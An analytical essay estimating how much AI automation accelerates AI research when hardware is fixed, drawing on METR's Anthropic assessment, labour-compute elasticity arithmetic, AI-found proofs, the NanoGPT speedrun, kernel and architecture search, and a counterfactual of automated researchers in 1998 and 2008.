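The main argument for large tests is that small ones can mislead researchers about advances that depend on scale, such as the transformer. Time also limits research, since a frontier training run can last three months or more. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found so many ideas that work best at large scale because compute kept growing. With fixed compute, researchers might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent. This is plausible, and it makes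 the past a less reliable guide to progress under fixed hardware, but nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

Chan and colleagues also point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers, and they take this as a reason to expect large gains from a bigger workforce. But progress can depend heavily on the existing researchers even if adding more would help little. In the earlier table, cutting labour to a tenth lowers output to 0.18 if the elasticity is 0.5, but only to 0.43 if it is 2. If anything, a dramatic slowdown would suggest that labour and compute are complements.

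### Anthropic's acceleration

Anthropic has published several measures of how much of its research work AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. Staff estimates of their own speed are also unreliable. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers typically reported that AI had tripled their speed but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

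In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of Anthropic's indicators.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff then worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.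 Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But experiment compute may also have grown faster. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, and that accounting for this extra compute lowers AI's share to less than half. Under Greenblatt's formula, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,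 labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale if labour and compute grow by the same factor. AI's share would then be 55% of 80%, or 44%.

Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He treats coding and other research work as two inputs to a researcher's output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI speeds up only coding, and the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is 1, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Other plausible elasticities barely change the result. Kwa settles on about 2.5 because AI probably helps less with the most important code.

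Kwa's estimate could still be too high. AI often writes more lines for the same function, and people now ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. If the new code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the estimate falls to about 2.

Even an accurate figure for merged code would measure only labour, so to estimate the speed of research, Kwa has to assume how labour combines with compute. With Greenblatt's formula and unchanged compute, 2.8 times the labour would make research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed would take 3.5 times the labour. But these estimates rely on assumed weights for labour and compute, which are the quantities an observer would want to measure.

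METR's estimate has the opposite problem, because it measures results while compute has also been growing, roughly threefold a year according to Kwa. Suppose labour grows tenfold and compute threefold. With equal weights, research output rises to 6.0 times its starting level if the elasticity is 2, 5.5 times if it is 1, and 4.6 times if it is 0.5. METR's data are so noisy that these outcomes are hard to tell apart. With compute fixed, the figures would be 4.3, 3.2 and 1.8. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a shortage of compute would be hard to notice while compute is growing this fast.

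### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would vary labour and compute separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers give research teams random amounts of each, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. For example, a developer could ask forty teams to lower the compute needed to train a language model to a given loss. Ten teams would get the usual resources, ten would get ten times the labour, ten would get ten times the compute, and ten would get ten times both. The last group would show how much progress results from increasing both inputs tenfold. The elasticity would be about 2 if ten times the labour alone produced as much progress as 4.3 times both inputs, and about 0.5 if it produced only as much as 1.8 times both.

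Small changes in labour wouldn't reveal much about the elasticity. With twice the labour and the same compute, output rises to 1.46 times its original level if the elasticity is 2 and 1.33 times if it is 0.5, a difference that chance could easily hide. The same problem affects a cheaper method that Cunningham and colleagues mention, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

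The developer would have to count the chips that run the agents as part of each team's compute, because otherwise the teams with more labour would also have more hardware. The experiment should last for months, since agents may find the easy improvements in the first few days. At the end, the developer should test the winning ideas in an expensive training run, much larger than the teams' compute allowed, to check that they still work near frontier scale.

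It may also be hard to recruit people for such experiments. METR (2026) began a trial in August 2025 to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, but the results became unreliable because many programmers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Varying the number of agents per team would avoid this, since nobody would have to give up AI. An AI company whose chip supply stopped growing while its agents kept improving would also provide useful evidence, if it published figures on its experiment compute and progress.

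## What could automated researchers discover on fixed hardware?

If a developer ran ten times as many automated researchers on the same chips, some kinds of discovery would speed up much more than others, depending on what researchers have to do to show that an idea works.

| Evidence needed | Examples | Main limit on fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| A proof or an exact check | Backpropagation, shorter ways to multiply matrices | The researchers' reasoning, and compute to run them |
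| Small experiments | Dropout, adversarial networks, FlashAttention | The number of tests the chips can run |
| A large training run, or a model that came out of one | Chain-of-thought prompting, most of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM | A few large runs a year |
| New chips, data or robots | Large networks that run badly on GPUs, robots that handle cloth | Years for chips, and the pace of collection for data |

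Extra researchers could make many of the discoveries that need only a proof or small experiments. They would make fewer of the discoveries that need large training runs, and they would have to wait for new chips and robots.

### Results that need only a proof

A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. The best earlier algorithm that made no random choices took time proportional to n × α(n), where n is the size of the network and α(n) is at most 4 for any network anyone could build. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed the α(n) factor in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the problem had been open for decades. He quotes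 the researchers' statement that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers then checked and simplified the argument.

On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that dates from the 1970s. Nobody had to run an experiment, because a proof covers every possible network. Both proofs came with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Aaronson thinks the two use similar techniques, so little would have changed if only one had been released.

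*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI tried an internal model on about 4,000 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and released 372 results. The model used little compute, about three hours per problem, or 32 hours per released result. More automated researchers could work through more problems, and the only compute they would take from experiments is the chips they run on.

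These results have had little effect on machine learning so far. In October, Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications, though he expects some once people understand the new ideas. One result from that month concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero. Josh Alman and Virginia Williams used a key idea from an Anthropic model to cut the time from about n² to n^1.9992. For a billion numbers, that saves a factor of n^0.0008, or about 1.7%, which any extra overhead in the new method would cancel.

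Matrix multiplication is closer to what neural networks compute. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications, and a computer can check each method exactly by expanding its formulas. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known count for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. Its method for two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers uses 48 multiplications, whereas applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. Applied recursively to 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the new method reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of (49/48)^6, or about 12%. It is unclear how much of this saving would remain on a GPU, whose matrix units multiply blocks of fixed size in the ordinary way and would have to wait for the extra additions.

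Mathematics alone can't tell researchers how well a new kind of network will perform after training. For that they need experiments.

### Three years of work on eight GPUs

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. The hardware and the source of training text stay the same, so all the progress comes from better methods and code. METR (2026) classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell by a factor of 31, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

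Most of this came from modest changes. METR attributes a factor of about 21 to shallow or moderate ideas, such as switching to a newly released attention library, which leaves about 1.5 for deeper ones. When the ideas are grouped by origin, those imported from papers and libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and ideas that contestants invented 1.6. The most important invention was Muon, an optimiser that evens out each update so that a few directions in a weight matrix don't dominate it. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both far larger models, later adopted it. Small experiments can therefore lead to a method that works at large scale, although METR warns that many speedrun tricks probably won't work at that scale.

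METR interviewed two of the competition's most active contributors and estimated that a 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. By then 82 records had produced a 33-fold speed-up, which equals about 350 successive improvements of 1%. At 16 hours each, that is 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work.

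A thousand automated researchers could do 5,600 hours of work in an afternoon, but they would soon be waiting for GPUs. At two minutes a run, one set of eight H100s can do about 263,000 runs a year, or five a week for each researcher. Several of those would have to be repeats, since a difference between two runs is often due to chance.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent along with a person. METR rates all four as shallow or moderate, but adds that recent human records look much the same. One agent, Station, found that the training program had been ignoring one of its settings, a mistake people had missed for months.

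Prime Intellect has since run agents on a larger scale, on a version of the speedrun that fixes the network and counts training steps instead of minutes. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did about 10,000 runs in two weeks. The best recipe needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record, and relied heavily on methods that people had posted during the competition. In one session, each idea had to pass a novelty check before the agents could test it, and they never improved on the baseline.

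Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) tested 18 leading models, which worked without internet access for up to about eight days. Claude Fable 5 cut the starting recipe from 3,290 steps to 2,726, 82% of the way to the human record of 2,600. Nearly all the models found the same good ideas. The best models differed in how they experimented, for example by retesting a rejected idea after the rest of the recipe had changed. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

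That could be a limit of the models or of the competition. A new method usually starts out worse than an old one that people have tuned for two years, so a contestant who needs a better score by tomorrow has good reason to drop the new one. The mathematical results of October and November are evidence that the models don't lack originality in general. For example, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture uses a construction that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for about 17 years, called "completely new". But some of these results came from newer models than those Prime Intellect tested, so the two sets of evidence aren't fully comparable.

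### Faster code for the same chips

AlphaEvolve also speeds up kernels, the low-level programs that run on a chip. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a method in which a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an automatic scorer. Language models propose changes to the program, the scorer runs each version, and the best correct versions become the starting points for further changes. The method suits fixed hardware well because timing a kernel takes seconds.

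Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made an important kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel therefore took up about a twentieth of the training time, since 5.3% × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 1%, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Automated researchers could speed up all the other kernels too, but large training runs already reach 30 to 50% of a chip's peak speed, so perfect code would make them only two to three times faster. Any further gain has to come from doing less arithmetic or using simpler number formats.

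METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked in August for signs that AI had sped up this kind of work. Several of its data series hold the hardware fixed, including the speedrun, the chess program Stockfish and a contest to train an image classifier on one GPU. In the image contest, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record time by about 23%. But none of these series showed a clear acceleration, although the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply. Companies may be keeping their best efficiency gains secret. Published successes can also overstate progress, as METR (2026) warned in July, because people seldom report failed attempts.

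### Automated architecture search

Older architecture search programs chose from a menu of parts that people had written, while newer systems write the network's code. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied one such system, ASI-Arch, to linear attention, a family of substitutes for ordinary attention that use less compute. ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million weights and retested about 150 designs at 340 million. Xu and colleagues called 105 of these state of the art and trained the top five at 1.3 billion weights. The best one averaged 52.01% on 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet, the human design that the search started from, and 51.38% for Mamba-2.

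There are good reasons to discount the number 105. On the six tests not used in the search, the five finalists beat DeltaNet by only 0.29 points on average. Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original in the same comparison, which suggests that differences of this size are partly noise. More than three quarters of the candidates passed the first stage, so that stage was not very selective. A language model classified about half of the design ideas as coming from a library of about 100 papers by human researchers. The finalists mostly add parallel paths and gates to DeltaNet, which is useful engineering within a known family of architectures.

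Later systems use better models and broader searches. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) searches for improvements to training data and training algorithms as well as architecture. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), Liu, An and colleagues gave each of 16 agents running GPT-6 Astra a background in a different discipline, such as dynamical systems. The agents had 80 attempts to improve a network of 150 million weights. Their best design adds a second, simpler memory to a recent human design, and at 1.3 billion weights it outperformed that design in every category of test. Without the assigned backgrounds, the search stopped improving early.

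That search needed little compute. Training a network with 150 million weights on 15 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, so the compute used for Grok 4 would be enough for about 37 million such runs. A large developer could therefore test a great many designs at this size without adding hardware.

None of these results is a new paradigm. The agents kept the kind of data, the training objective and the tests that people had set for them. An agent told to lower a given loss has no reason to ask whether it is the right one, but the diffusion models of 2020 succeeded despite doing poorly on the measure that many researchers had used until then.

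### What large models already make possible

Fixed hardware still allows some large experiments. Chips that finish a frontier training run in three months could do four such runs a year, or about 400 runs with a hundredth of the compute, if they were used for nothing else. Fixed hardware most restricts the discovery of ideas whose value grows with scale. Using the higher figures in a 2025 preprint by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought reports that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it reports, the factor would have been only 155. Most of that smaller gain came from the transformer.

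Forethought also sees a case for optimism. If each level of compute makes a new set of methods worthwhile, the chips of 2026 may have done so for many methods that nobody has looked for yet. A thousand extra researchers could then make progress for some time without new chips.

Automated researchers could also study existing models. Chain-of-thought prompting and R1-Zero both came from work on models that had already been trained, and both cost far less than a frontier training run. Automated researchers will probably find more methods of this kind, which is the best reason to think the paradigm could still change on fixed hardware.

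Automated researchers can't produce new physical inputs through software alone. They can write simulators, practice tasks and training text, and they can design a chip, but they can't measure how a towel folds without touching one, or train a large network on a chip that no factory has made.

### Would cheap expert code end the hardware lottery?

Capsule networks ran badly on GPUs partly because nobody had written good kernels for them. If an agent can write such kernels overnight, a researcher with an unusual idea no longer needs a team of specialists to test it fairly. Fully homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data without decrypting it, is an extreme case because it has nothing to do with neural networks. Engineers are using AlphaEvolve to adapt it to TPUs. With similar help, some methods that researchers dropped for being slow might turn out to be usable.

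Some methods would still suit the chips better than others, and the search systems have rules that exclude slow ones. ASI-Arch stops any training run that takes more than twice as long as the baseline. Liu and colleagues reject a design before training if each step takes at least 1.2 times as long as the baseline's. A network with scattered zero weights that learned twice as much from each example but took five times as long to run would fail both tests, and nobody would find out how well it learned. These rules make sense for someone who wants a better model on today's GPUs. Over thousands of automated experiments, though, they would filter out ideas that lose the hardware lottery more consistently than human researchers have.

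Developers can choose other rules, such as those of the speedrun track that counts training steps and ignores running time. An optimiser that runs slowly but needs few steps can win on that track. A fair trial requires suitable settings as well as good code. In May, Prime Intellect's agents gave up on an optimiser called SOAP without readjusting the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. By the last session, both agents' best recipes included SOAP.

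Automated researchers should therefore weaken the software lottery a great deal by making code easier to write. They would weaken the hardware lottery less, because no program can make a GPU multiply scattered numbers as efficiently as dense blocks. Testing ideas on simulated chips would be fairer, but developers would have to use compute on ideas they couldn't deploy for years.

### A thousand researchers in 1998 and 2008

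Suppose a thousand tireless researchers in 1998 know everything published by then and nothing later. Each has an ordinary workstation that sustains 70 to 260 million FLOP per second, the range used in the earlier estimate for AlexNet. Together, the machines can do 2 to 8 × 10^18 FLOP in a year.

Automated researchers would surely find dropout and ReLUs. The modernised version of LeCun's digit reader would have taken almost 12 days to train on a 1989 workstation, or about half a day in 1998 if speed doubled every two years. Each researcher could train it 700 times a year, and its improvement over the original is easy to see. Adversarial networks would work on digits too. The benefit of shortcuts between layers would be harder to see. The team could discover that shortcuts make a 50-layer network trainable, but such a network would have little advantage over a shallow one on small images of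 digits.

It is harder to say whether the team would have discovered the transformer. A month on one workstation gives about 4 × 10^14 FLOP, enough to train a model with 1.8 million weights on 36 million tokens. If the curves of Gundlach and colleagues hold at that size, a modern transformer would need about a sixth of the compute of an LSTM, which had been published only the year before. The team could notice that difference. But language researchers in 1998 compared everything with n-gram models, which could be trained on far more text in the same time and would probably still have performed better. Pooling the workstations wouldn't have helped much with large networks. Sending AlexNet's 60 million weights (240 megabytes) over a 100-megabit office network takes about 20 seconds, and training involves hundreds of thousands of updates.

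If the team were instead working in 2008, and each researcher had a graphics card 40% as fast as those that trained AlexNet, the cards together could do about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, roughly a thousand times as much as the workstations. Ignoring the smaller memory of cards at the time, one card would take 28 days to train AlexNet, so the team could do 13,000 runs a year, whereas Krizhevsky had time for about 65.

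They would lack ImageNet, which Li's group was still building, but they could label photographs themselves. If a thousand people split 1.2 million photographs, each would label 1,200, which takes a little over three hours at ten seconds per photograph. Finding suitable pictures and checking the labels would make the job several times longer, but it would still take only days or weeks, so by 2008 building such a dataset mostly required somebody to decide to do it.

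| Method | 1998 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout and ReLUs | Yes, on digits | Yes, on photographs |
| Adversarial networks | Yes, on digits | Yes, on small photographs |
| Shortcuts in deep networks | Testable, with little visible benefit | Yes |
| Diffusion models | Toy versions only | Yes, about 9 months on one card |
| Transformer | Better than an LSTM, probably worse than n-grams | Yes, 13 cards for a month |
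| Chain-of-thought prompting | No | No, 46 years on all the cards for a model like GPT-3 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | No | No, 460 years for a model like DeepSeek-V3 |

The 2008 team could plausibly have developed AlexNet by 2009 or 2010 and the translation transformer soon afterwards, seven years early. There was enough text, since Google was already training its n-gram models on trillions of words. By training transformers of several sizes, the team could also have found that loss falls smoothly with compute, and used that trend to predict the loss of a model as large as GPT-3. But they could not have known that such a model could solve school mathematics problems if it wrote out its steps.

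The table lists only ideas that worked, which makes the exercise look easier than it was. The 1998 team might instead have pursued sparse and recurrent networks, which would have looked relatively good on their machines because a CPU can skip zeros more easily than a GPU can and handles sequential steps well. If a thousand people had improved those methods for a decade, they would have had a long lead in theory and tuned code by the time the first programmable graphics cards went on sale.
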